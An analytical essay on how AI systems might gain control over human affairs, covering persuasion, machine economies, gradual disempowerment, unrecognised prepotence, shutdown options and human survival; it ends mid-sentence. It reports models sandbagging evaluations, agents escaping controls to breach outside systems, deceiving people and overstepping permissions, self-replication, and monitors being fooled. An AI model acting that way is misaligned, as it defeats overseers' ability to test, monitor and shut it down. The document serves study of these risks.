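Officials could gradually stop overruling a reliable AI adviser. Of all the ways influence could become control, this one requires the least capability from the AI. The adviser would only have to be better than the officials in one field, such as running an electricity grid, and would need no charm or talent for manipulation. A narrow system might therefore be enough to control that field in practice. But it would control only that field, and the officials could take back their decisions as long as they still knew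 how to make them. No experiments have tested whether senior officials really stop overruling a reliable AI over several years, so this remains plausible but unproven.

### Why opinion is not control

Even if an AI persuaded most of a country that machines should run its farms and power stations, legislators would still have to pass laws, courts would have to uphold them, and owners and workers would have to comply. Each step would take time and give opponents a chance to organise. Most of the effect of a single conversation disappears within a year, so the AI would have to keep persuading people throughout.

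A persuasive AI would also have to compete with other persuaders. If two parties have equally good chatbots, much of their influence may cancel out, as it does with rival advertising. This protection would fail if one company supplied the AI that nearly everyone talked to. In their paper on the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive models could gain power by deciding what the models argue for. An AI that controlled the company that supplied it would have the same advantage.

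Countries are also rivals, so a population that gave up its resources would worry its neighbours, who might refuse to follow or might intervene. To dominate humanity, the AI would have to succeed in nearly every powerful country, across different languages, political systems and levels of trust in machines. Distrust may not be a reliable defence, though. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.

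### Persuading a few people

An AI might need to persuade only a few powerful people, rather than the public. Hindenburg's decision to appoint Hitler chancellor in 1933 mattered more than millions of votes, and an AI might look for someone with similar power, such as a president, a general or the head of an AI company. It might also target the people who check whether it is safe. Persuading five auditors to approve a dangerous system would be much easier than persuading five million voters, and it might happen without anyone else knowing.

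The best reason not to take much comfort from the weak effects on mass opinion is that an AI could also influence a leader who consults it every day. Such a leader already gives the AI the exposure that the secret chatbot lacked. The conversations can be long, and the leader chooses the topic, so the AI does not have to steer the discussion towards politics.

But the experiments provide little evidence about leaders, because nearly all the participants were members of the public who had little to lose by changing their minds. Leaders have advisers, rivals and more time to check a claim, and they usually know more about the subject. In the contest with experts, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, but it remained (5.4 points compared with 7.0). Checking a claim also helps less if a leader's staff ask the same AI.

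Institutions can reduce the risk by requiring several people to agree. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of persuading any one official to give it control of a weapons system. If one signature is enough, it succeeds 30% of the time. If it needs five and the officials judge independently, its chance is:

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

The chance of persuading all five officials is about one in 400 if each judges independently, but real officials talk to one another and defer to the most senior. An AI that persuaded the right one first might then persuade the other four much more easily, and it could try again after a failure unless somebody reported the attempt.

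## Could many limited systems dominate together?

A group of limited AI systems could take control of the world's resources if together they did all the work that people now do to keep an economy running. None of them would need to plan a takeover or persuade anyone to allow one. But the group would have to cover almost every essential job, so it is doubtful whether it would still lack general intelligence as a whole.

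### Why a collection can count as one system

Critch and Krueger count any collection of automated decision-makers as an AI system because they care about the machines' combined effect on the world and don't want their argument to depend on a machine that resembles a person. Similarly, no single driver causes a traffic jam, and nobody could predict it by inspecting one car.

They also think a powerful system would rarely remain the only one. Its makers could profit by selling copies, and rivals who saw what it could do would try to build their own. Outsiders would demand a share of control, and the makers might disagree about how to use the system. Research on how to make one machine obey one owner would then cover only a small part of the problem.

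In Critch and Krueger's example, group A's system becomes prepotent by adopting an algorithm that group B has published. Each group could have tested its own work and correctly found that it was not prepotent alone. Nobody would have tested the combination or tried to make it safe, because nobody planned it. Critch and Krueger therefore think it would be relatively likely to cause extinction.

They compare this to carbon emissions, where each country follows its own incentives and the harm comes from the total. Some members of both groups might even foresee the result and carry on, because their own products would suffer if they stopped. Testing every combination in advance would be hopeless, since a thousand published tools can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

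But group A's system is already powerful and needs only one more ability. The example shows that responsibility for a dangerous system can be divided among several groups, but not that many weak systems add up to a strong one.

### An economy without people

The machine economy is a better test, because no single company in it has to be powerful on its own. In this scenario from Critch and Krueger, automated companies first replace human-run ones, then take over the supply of raw materials, and finally keep production growing without human workers or customers. People then lose their bargaining power, because they can no longer withhold anything the companies need.

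People have leverage today because the economy depends on their labour and spending. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). A company that treated everyone badly enough would lose its staff and its sales. If the economy no longer needed people, the company could keep producing and selling even if everyone stopped working and shopping.

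The companies could then exhaust resources or pollute the air with no commercial reason to stop. Critch and Krueger think people would be in danger unless the leading companies coordinated to provide or allow something like welfare and environmental protection.

Doing without people entirely is the hardest step. If the machines still need people for 1% of essential work, those people can halt everything else by refusing to work, and their bargaining power may grow as more of the economy depends on them.

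### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch retold the machine economy as four short stories about a "production web". In one of them, competing firms sell software that helps managers run a company. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another. They replace their remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages, and adopt digital currencies because human banks are too slow. Regulators then have no paper trail to follow.

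Meanwhile the companies sell excellent goods at very low prices, so it is hard to convince a court that they are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are dangerous, people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humanity goes extinct.

In the other stories, engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate and countries relax their rules to attract business, or automated organisations complete most of the process in little more than a year. The result is the same in each, because companies must produce faster and more cheaply to survive. Critch compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, making one AI system safe or closing one company would not change the outcome, because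 a competitor would take its place.

The production web adds a mechanism to the machine economy, with competition moving companies from each step to the next. But Critch also assumes that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training and drift away from what people want. And software that can manage any company's staff, including disputes among them, isn't very limited.

### Gradual disempowerment

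Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people. A government that relies on its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a reason to educate them and listen to them. If machines supplied the money and the soldiers, that reason would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an idea that ruined the people who believed it tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea.

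These changes would also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, and so weaken the laws that might slow them down.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of the economy, though they may become richer. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Even relative disempowerment would amount to dominance if people could not reverse or limit it.

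Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards disaster with almost no opposition, and that their feedback loops only make things worse. But people also act on what they expect, as when a rumour of bankruptcy makes customers withdraw their money from a sound bank. Fear of AI could therefore cause major conflicts before machines control anything.

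This is a good objection to treating the slide as inevitable, especially at the start, when strikes and boycotts still work. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but think it would be costly. If some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to keep their people in charge, the most powerful economies might be the ones where people had the least power. Jedlička shows that the gradual scenarios leave out some possible futures, but not that resistance would succeed.

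### Wages when a machine costs 50 cents an hour

Suppose a machine can do an hour of a person's work for 50 cents. Employers will not pay a person much more than that for the same work:

highest wage = machine's cost per hour × (person's hourly output ÷ machine's hourly output)

If the person works twice as fast as the machine, the limit is $1. If they are equally fast, someone who works 2,000 hours a year earns $1,000.

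Cheap machine labour would also lower the price of most things people buy, so a low wage might go further than it does now. But it can't create more land, and the owners of data centres and solar farms may bid up the price of land and energy. Here is a made-up budget for someone who used to earn $10 an hour:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services that machines can provide | $14,000 | $700 |
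| Land and energy | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Total cost of living | $20,000 | $12,700 |
| Wages for 2,000 hours | $20,000 | $1,000 |

The cost of living has fallen by more than a third, but wages now cover only about 8% of it.

Whether this would happen depends on how scarce computing power and land become. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages end up tied to the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, which might be high because computers have other valuable uses. In the model, workers as a group earn more than they did before AGI, because they could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This argument fails if the zone needs land that the machines' owners also want.

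Even in Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Suppose wages and income from computing both start at 100. If computing income doubles every year for ten years and wages stay the same, labour's share falls from 50% to about 0.1%, which is relative disempowerment even though nobody's pay has been cut.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) is more pessimistic because it includes fixed resources such as land. In its simple model, if the number of workers (counting machines) and the amount of other capital both grow *n* times while land and technology stay the same, wages change as follows:

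new wage = old wage × *n*^(−*c*)

Here *c* is land's share of income. If *c* is 10%, a thousandfold expansion only halves wages, and better technology could easily make up for that. If *c* is 30%, wages fall by 87%. In an economy of human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the scarcity of survivors pushes wages back up. This limit no longer holds if machines can do the same work and need only electricity. The article's forecast is a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

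### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists answer that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. Even someone who is worse than a machine at everything has a comparative advantage in the work where the gap is proportionally smallest.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith imagines a unit of computing power that can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. The same unit could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it for medicine would lose $1,000 of value, so the human doctor keeps the job.

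The human doctor's pay depends on what computing is worth elsewhere. The human does a fifth as much as the AI doctor, so replacing the human takes a fifth of a unit of computing. At $2,000 a unit, that would cost $400, so hiring the human for $200 is cheaper. If computing became so plentiful that another unit was worth only $2.50, replacing the human would cost 50 cents, and the human could not charge more. The human would still gain from trade, but couldn't live on 50 cents. *On comparative advantage and AGI* says that no "iron law of economics" ensures enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

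Smith replies that a richer society would keep finding valuable uses for computing, so computing would stay expensive. But he accepts that this may not be enough if AI competes with people for land and energy. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed after the car arrived because people had better uses for the city land and labour that horses required. Smith therefore favours some limit on the land and energy that data centres can use. His optimism is reasonable if there is such a limit, since comparative advantage alone guarantees very little.

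All these economic arguments assume that AI can do nearly everything. A collection of limited systems might leave some essential jobs to people, and Restrepo finds that workers whose tasks can't yet be automated may earn large premiums. The premium disappears once machines can do the last of those tasks. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a similar path, in which wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. So rising wages would be poor evidence that people were keeping their bargaining power.

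### But people own the companies

People could keep control even if wages were low. They own the companies, so they would receive the profits. They can also vote to tax the largest owners and share out the revenue. If machines made the economy ten times larger, a 10% tax would raise as much as the whole economy produced before. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income, or treating computing power as a public resource like land. Smith thinks most governments would step in before people starved.

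This is the best objection to the machine economy, because it means mass poverty would be a political failure rather than an economic necessity. But the objection holds only if ownership and votes still give people power over what the machines do.

Ownership is a legal claim that courts and police must enforce. Owners may also have to delegate their decisions to AI to keep up with competitors. In Critch's stories, the companies still have human boards, but the board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid technological change. England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many people also own no shares.

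If machine labor funded the government and the government redistributed the money, people would depend on the state for income while the state no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say redistribution merely shifts the burden from the economy to the state.

The comparison with oil states is not conclusive. Norway has earned huge oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy, so a government can stay responsive without relying mainly on taxes on its citizens' wages. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians as soldiers, judges and officials. A state that had automated those jobs too would have fewer reasons to accept an election result it didn't like.

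### The flash crash of 2010

Interacting systems can also cause harm much faster than an economy changes. On 6 May 2010, when investors were already nervous, a large investor used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. Trading programs at competing firms reacted to the falling price and to one another. Within minutes, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its opening level. Some shares in healthy companies sold for one cent.

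The crash could happen without any of the programs having it as a goal or understanding it. Critch and Krueger use the episode to suggest that unexpected interactions could do much more damage if AI gave algorithms a wider range of actions.

However, the market recovered most of its losses within about twenty minutes. An automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. People could undo much of the damage because it consisted of records, they still ran the exchanges, and the programs that caused the sudden drop had no way to make it last.

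Some physical damage cannot be undone. In a story that Critch calls "Flash War", two countries set up systems to detect an attack and retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In another version, people make the final decision, but the result is the same because their orders are to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. Even this would be destruction rather than dominance, since the systems would not control anything afterwards.

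### When people supply the missing abilities

A group of limited systems can also include people, who may supply the planning that the machines lack. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, sabotaged Iranian centrifuges by following a strategy that people had devised. They chose the target, studied the equipment and decided when to strike.

Someone with much better tools might use one system to break into computers, another to persuade officials and a third to run captured factories. The person and machines together could have all three of Carlsmith's properties (advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness), even if the machines alone had only the first.

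This would become dominance by AI only if the person could no longer control the machines. For example, a dictator might die, and automated guards might continue to follow their orders to keep everyone else away from the mines and power stations.

Relying on a human planner also has weaknesses. One person can direct only so many systems, and the messages and payments involved may expose the plan. A system that made its own plans would avoid some of these problems, so a human planner is not a perfect substitute for one.

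The helpers don't need to share a plan, though. In a partly automated economy, thousands of managers might each make the decisions that their company's software couldn't, because that was their job. They would cover the gaps in the machines' abilities until better machines replaced them. A missing ability therefore protects people only if nobody has a reason to supply it.

### Would the group itself be generally intelligent?

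A group of machines that ran a whole economy would have to make chips, fight crop diseases, repair power stations and deal with unforeseen accidents. If a single AI did all this, most people would call it an AGI. It seems odd to deny the group that label just because its abilities are spread over many machines.

But a group of systems might cover every existing job and still be unable to handle a new one. For example, ten thousand programs might each be expert at one job, but none has the job of finding out why ore from a new mine is clogging the smelters. The chemistry and repair programs may together have the knowledge needed to find the answer, but production stops because nothing combines that knowledge. A general intelligence would notice the problem and work on it.

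Competition might partly make up for this. If thousands of smelters ran slightly different programs, the few that happened to cope would survive and others could copy them. But this would be slow and wasteful, and it would work better against a recurring fault than against people who kept changing how they attacked.

Whether the machines count as one general intelligence or ten thousand narrow ones matters for forecasting, though it makes no difference to people who have lost access to farmland. If the group needs all the abilities of an AGI, someone who thinks AGI is decades away can reasonably expect a fully independent machine economy to be decades away too. A partly automated economy, in which people still fill the gaps, could arrive much sooner.

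## Would people recognise such a system in time and be able to stop it?

Any of these routes to dominance could fail if people noticed the danger early and shut the system down. AI companies can probably still do that with models that run on their own computers. Shutting down copies scattered across other people's hardware would be much harder. An AI-run economy would also be hard to stop if people relied on it for food and power.

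### Unrecognised prepotence

Critch and Krueger warn that developers might release a prepotent system without realising it is prepotent. They call this unrecognised prepotence, and the mistake can happen before or after release.

Developers may release a system without checking whether people could stop it, or they may check and get the wrong answer. A system that people could stop at release may also become prepotent once it is in use. Its developers might not know what it can now reach, or they might have that information but ignore it or fail to see the danger. The makers of an open-weight model are especially likely to know too little, since they can't see who is running it or what tools people have added.

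Either mistake makes harm more likely, because the developers base their safety work on a false estimate of the system's reach. A company that expects its model to cause a few days of disruption at worst will prepare backups and put an engineer on call. Even excellent precautions of this kind may be useless against a system that can spread worldwide. Developers who knew their system would be unstoppable would presumably take extreme care to keep the Earth habitable, but they would have no reason to do so if they didn't know.

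A system might also appear weaker than it is. Critch and Krueger point out that selection alone can cause this, without any intention to deceive. Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a model, ten of which have a dangerous ability, and a test detects nine of the ten. The company discards those nine and picks one of the other 91 at random. Its chance of picking a dangerous version has fallen from 10% to about 1%. But the remaining dangerous version is the one the test missed, so passing the same test again would add little evidence that the chosen version is safe.

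Some models behave differently during tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review published in February, describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Leading models are also starting to distinguish tests from real use. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until people were already using the model.

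### Dangerous combinations

Tests usually measure one skill at a time, such as hacking or persuasion. A model could get a moderate score on each test and still be dangerous if its skills worked well together. Experts don't agree on which combination of skills would let an AI escape control, or how strong each skill would have to be.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to measure the combination. They gave 13 models 29 kinds of task and combined the results into three scores, for misaligned motives, the ability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They then multiplied the three:

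risk score = motive × capability × evasion

The three scores are multiplied, so a model must do fairly well on all of them to get a high overall score. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a model with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.081, while a model with 0.5 on each gets 0.125. A simple average would rank them the other way round, at 0.63 and 0.5.

Huang and colleagues then put the models through 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case only if it achieved a harmful goal and a second AI, acting as a monitor, missed it. Models with higher risk scores failed more often (a correlation of 0.84). For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini was more prone to failure because it was more likely to evade the monitor.

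This is good evidence that capability alone is a poor measure of danger, but 13 models are too few for a precise result. The true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.54 to 0.95, and it was only 0.57 when the researchers compared individual scenarios instead of averages. They also built the scenarios from the same qualities that the score measures, so some agreement was to be expected. Because the score describes one model at a time, it would miss a case like Critch and Krueger's, in which one group's system gets its missing ability from another group's algorithm.

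### How replication dropped out of company policies

AI companies publish safety policies that require stronger safeguards when a model crosses certain thresholds. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, the company could release a model only if the model was well short of the thresholds, or if the company had added the required safeguards and reassessed it.

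When Anthropic introduced the policy in September 2023, early signs of autonomous replication required safeguards at a level called ASL-3. Version 2.0, in 2024, turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which called for more testing and preparation but did not automatically require the safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds, as Air and colleagues recount. In 2025, OpenAI similarly moved replication from a "tracked" category, which could hold up a release, to a "research" category, which could not.

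Anthropic presented the 2024 checkpoint as a step on the way to greater dangers, chiefly AI that automates AI research. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave more general reasons, saying it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent. In April, it clarified the threshold for automated AI research, which concerns AI that doubles the rate of progress. OpenAI reserved its tracked category for risks it considered plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible, and judged that replication did not yet meet all these conditions.

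*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had substantially changed the ASL-3 threshold without giving its reasoning. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* complained that the 2024 version mentioned replication only in parentheses and did not deal with a model copying itself off the company's servers. The research centre GovAI was more sympathetic to the 2026 version. Its reviewers wrote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that they preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments it wouldn't keep in practice. They thought the effect would depend on how Anthropic used the new policy and how its rivals reacted.

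There is a reasonable case for dropping the threshold. Replication does no harm by itself, and models that anyone can download can already do it in laboratories, so holding back one company's model would not prevent it. The change also made less practical difference than it might seem, because Anthropic had applied ASL-3 safeguards to its leading model in May 2025 because of a different risk, that it could help people make weapons.

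Anthropic's timing is harder to defend, because it removed replication in the same month that it released Claude Opus 4.6, which installed a working copy of another model in 81% of Palisade's runs. A capable model might also keep running in places where a weaker one would soon fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists replication and resistance to shutdown among the warning signs that researchers should track.

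GovAI notes that 11 other companies have adopted similar policies, and that these policies became a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law covers cases where a model evades its developer's control, if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. That threshold is far below dominance, so the law should apply long before a system is prepotent. But each company still has considerable freedom to choose its own tests.

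### The incidents of 2026

Several AI models entered outside computer systems without permission in 2026. OpenAI agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Anthropic described four other cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error gave the models internet access, and they broke into real systems. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

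In *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, Goncalves De Oliviera urges scepticism about claims that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have "gone rogue". Some scepticism is justified. A model in a hacking test is supposed to break into things, so the incidents are weak evidence that models seek power. But they do show models reaching systems that their developers mistakenly believed were out of reach, and unrecognised prepotence would begin with the same kind of error.

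The incidents led to investigations and new procedures, not a lasting struggle for control. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it now trains its leading models without live internet access. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

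The best independent evidence on whether such a system could last comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. According to METR's summary of the conclusions, *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

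METR found that the agents could do software work that would take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the job or make it look finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

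These findings describe the models of February and March 2026, and METR expected tougher rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was also reassuring about that period, finding that AI had shown the ability to persist against shutdown only in certain laboratory settings and in limited forms. Later tests have weakened part of that reassurance by showing that models can now take over poorly defended machines and copy themselves there. The tests haven't shown that the copies could survive a determined effort to remove them.

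### Notice, locate, agree, switch off, keep off

To stop an AI system, people have to notice the problem, locate the system, agree to act, switch it off and keep it off. Different steps are likely to fail for different systems:

| Step | Copies on scattered hardware | An economy people depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hard while the copies are few | The companies are visible, but the loss of control may have no clear date |
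| Locate | Hard, because the copies may be in many countries | Easy, because factories and data centres have addresses |
| Agree | Easier, once people know what is responsible | Very hard, because each country loses by stopping alone |
| Switch off | Easy for any one machine | Possible, but it may cost many lives |
| Keep off | Very hard, because one surviving copy could start again | Hard, because anyone who restarts gains an advantage |

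Detecting attacks is difficult even inside AI companies. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials for each. The monitoring caught eight attacks in all ten trials but missed 20 every time. These were consistent blind spots rather than random misses, so running the monitoring more often would not help much.

A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. Current models have to do their hard thinking in written text that monitors can read, so METR thinks it would be very hard for them to disable or fool the monitors. This protection depends on models continuing to reason in readable text.

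A company has a good chance of stopping a system on its own servers if an alarm sounds. At OpenAI, the alarm goes to staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says this alarm system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. Replication has so far taken longer than 30 minutes. In Palisade's demonstration across three continents, each new copy took about 54 minutes on average.

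None of this helps once copies are running elsewhere. Air and colleagues point out that people can't contain such an agent at a single point and have to disable every copy. Governments would also have to work out what they were facing. For RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to identify who or what was responsible, because the international response depended on it. Countries are unlikely to cooperate if one blames AI and another suspects a rival's army.

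Keeping the system off may be the hardest step. If a worldwide clean-up removes 99.9% of 10,000 copies, ten remain. If those double every week and people have stopped looking for them, there will be 10,000 again in about ten weeks. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) therefore separates containment, which halts the system's activity, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. Lifting containment before neutralisation is complete would let the surviving copies multiply again.

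In 2024, the Center for a New American Security proposed AI chips that work only with valid authorisation. Governments could then stop a system by withholding authorisation, without having to find every copy. The chips would have to withstand sophisticated tampering, and countries would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip had the mechanism. Chips already in use would not have it, and some models that can copy themselves run on a single older processor.

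### Worldwide last resorts

If an AI had spread across the globe, switching off one company's servers would not be enough to stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examined three drastic measures that the United States might conceivably take quickly and alone.

The most destructive option for stopping such a system is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that strongly affecting even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings might still shield many computers, while power grids could suffer severe damage. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

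Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the system to spread and coordinate, but it wouldn't remove them. The internet has no central switch, and many of the organisations that run it are outside the United States. A shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and the control of essential services, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

The remaining option is to release specialised AI that either hunts the rogue copies or competes with them for computing power. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other options, and it would do less damage, but nobody has built such a tool. People might lose control of it too, and the restrictions that kept it obedient could make it too weak to win. However, its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take computers wherever it could.

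Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, so prevention and advance planning are essential. That conclusion applies to an extreme case, an AI that threatens people worldwide and can survive without human maintainers. No AI today can do that. Vermeer also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which would probably be better if people knew where the AI was.

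### Switching off what people depend on

A machine economy would need a different response, because there may be no adversary. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI works against people, from accidental loss of control, which includes people becoming too dependent on AI to agree to switch it off. An adversary adapts, so governments need a planned series of increasingly severe measures. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like the one that paused trading in the 2010 flash crash.

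Circuit breakers work better against sudden accidents than slow ones. A rule can pause trading when prices fall too fast, but it is hard to write one that detects when people have lost their bargaining power. Even if everyone recognised the problem, shutting the system down for a long time could cut off food, medicine and electricity for billions of people.

The cost of a shutdown affects how early people would be willing to act. Let *p* be the chance that a system will become unstoppable if people leave it alone, *D* the harm if it does, and *S* the harm from shutting it down now. If the shutdown would work, it is worth doing when:

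*p* > *S*/*D*

If *D* is 100 and *S* is 20, leaders should act once they think the chance is above 20%. If backup food and power supplies reduced *S* to 5, they should act once it is above 5%, when the evidence was much weaker and the system perhaps much smaller. Gruetzemacher argues for such preparations partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know people can get through it. Unlike a pause in AI development, these preparations would also help in other disasters, and countries could start on them without waiting for their rivals.

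But backup supplies are of limited use if nobody can operate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after three months with AI support. That is a small loss in one profession, and the clinicians could presumably relearn the skill. But after decades of automation, few people might be left who had ever run a power grid or a large farm without AI.

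## Would humans survive losing control of the Earth to such a system?

Humans might survive losing control of the Earth, but only if the planet stayed within the narrow conditions that human bodies need. Critch and Krueger think most unstoppable AI systems would push it outside those conditions. Researchers at RAND looked for ways an AI could kill everyone and found that doing so would be very hard. These views conflict less than they seem to, because RAND's hypothetical AI has to act against people who are still in control, while Critch and Krueger consider what happens after people have lost it.

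### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger call their reasoning the Human Fragility Argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. Humans can survive only within a narrow range of physical conditions.
2. Machines can operate in a much wider range.
3. A prepotent AI would change the whole Earth, and humans could not stop or reverse the change.
4. Most possible changes of that kind would breach at least one of the conditions humans need.
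5. So a prepotent AI would probably make the Earth unsurvivable, unless people had made an effort to render it safe.

Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, tolerable temperatures, air pressure and radiation levels, and an environment free of many poisons. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where humans would need life-support equipment to survive.

The length of the list matters because a single failure is enough. Suppose there are seven conditions, and a large change has a 90% chance of leaving each one intact. If the chances are independent, the chance that all seven stay intact is:

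0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

Each condition is unlikely to fail, but the odds are about even that at least one will. Multiplying the chances in this way probably overstates the danger, because it treats the conditions as independent when they are linked. For example, a freeze that turned the water to ice would also kill the crops. If failures tend to happen together, the chance that nothing fails is higher.

### Does each step hold?

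Humans are physically fragile, but technology lets them live in a wider range of conditions. People spend winters in Antarctica and months in submarines. A few thousand people might survive a ruined atmosphere in sealed shelters if the machines outside left them enough power and spare parts.

The claim about machines is true of machines in general but less true of today's AI. Data centres need cooling, steady power and human technicians. A system that still depended on people or a stable climate might protect them for a time, if it could recognise that it needed them.

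A prepotent system, even if humans couldn't stop it, might also transform the Earth once and then stop growing because it had finished its task or run out of some material. Critch and Krueger's argument is most convincing for changes that build up over time, since even a slow change will eventually exceed what humans can survive if it never ends.

The claim that most possible changes would be fatal is the hardest to assess, because it requires a way of counting possibilities. Suppose the only change is a rise in temperature of between 0.01°C and 100°C, and that people die out if the rise exceeds 12°C. If every degree counts equally, people survive only 12% of the possible changes. If every tenfold range counts equally, so that a rise of 0.1–1°C is as likely as one of 10–100°C, they survive 77%. The method of counting still matters a great deal if the smallest changes are excluded because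 a prepotent system must have at least as much impact as humanity. Leaving out every rise below the 1.3°C or so that people have already caused gives 11% and 51%.

Even a good method of counting wouldn't settle whether humans would survive, because real systems aren't random. In an interview quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch compares human survival to a car staying on the road. There are far more places off the road than on it, but most cars stay on it because somebody is steering. Similarly, people design AI systems and choose which ones to keep, and a company would soon withdraw a product that poisoned its customers.

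However, people can only select against harm that shows up while they still have a choice. Coal and oil spread across the world because they were useful, long before most people worried about the climate. Customers' choices would also do little to shape a machine that had been copying itself in the wild, where the versions that spread fastest would become the most common.

### How much would effort help?

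Critch and Krueger accept that humanity might survive handing control of the Earth to a prepotent AI if AI researchers as a whole worked seriously on preserving human existence. They don't estimate how much work would be enough. Such an estimate would require a rigorous theory of what keeps humanity as a whole safe, which nobody has.

Two bodies of research point in opposite directions. In 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are normal in some systems because they are so complex and tightly coupled. Their parts interact in ways nobody expects, and a fault spreads before anyone can contain it. If AI made the whole world into such a system, people should expect catastrophes by default. But researchers who study "highly reliable organisations" have found that well-managed groups can run hazardous systems for decades without a serious incident.

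But a few good decades are not enough for a system that people can never switch off. With a 0.1% chance of a fatal error each year, the chance of avoiding one is:

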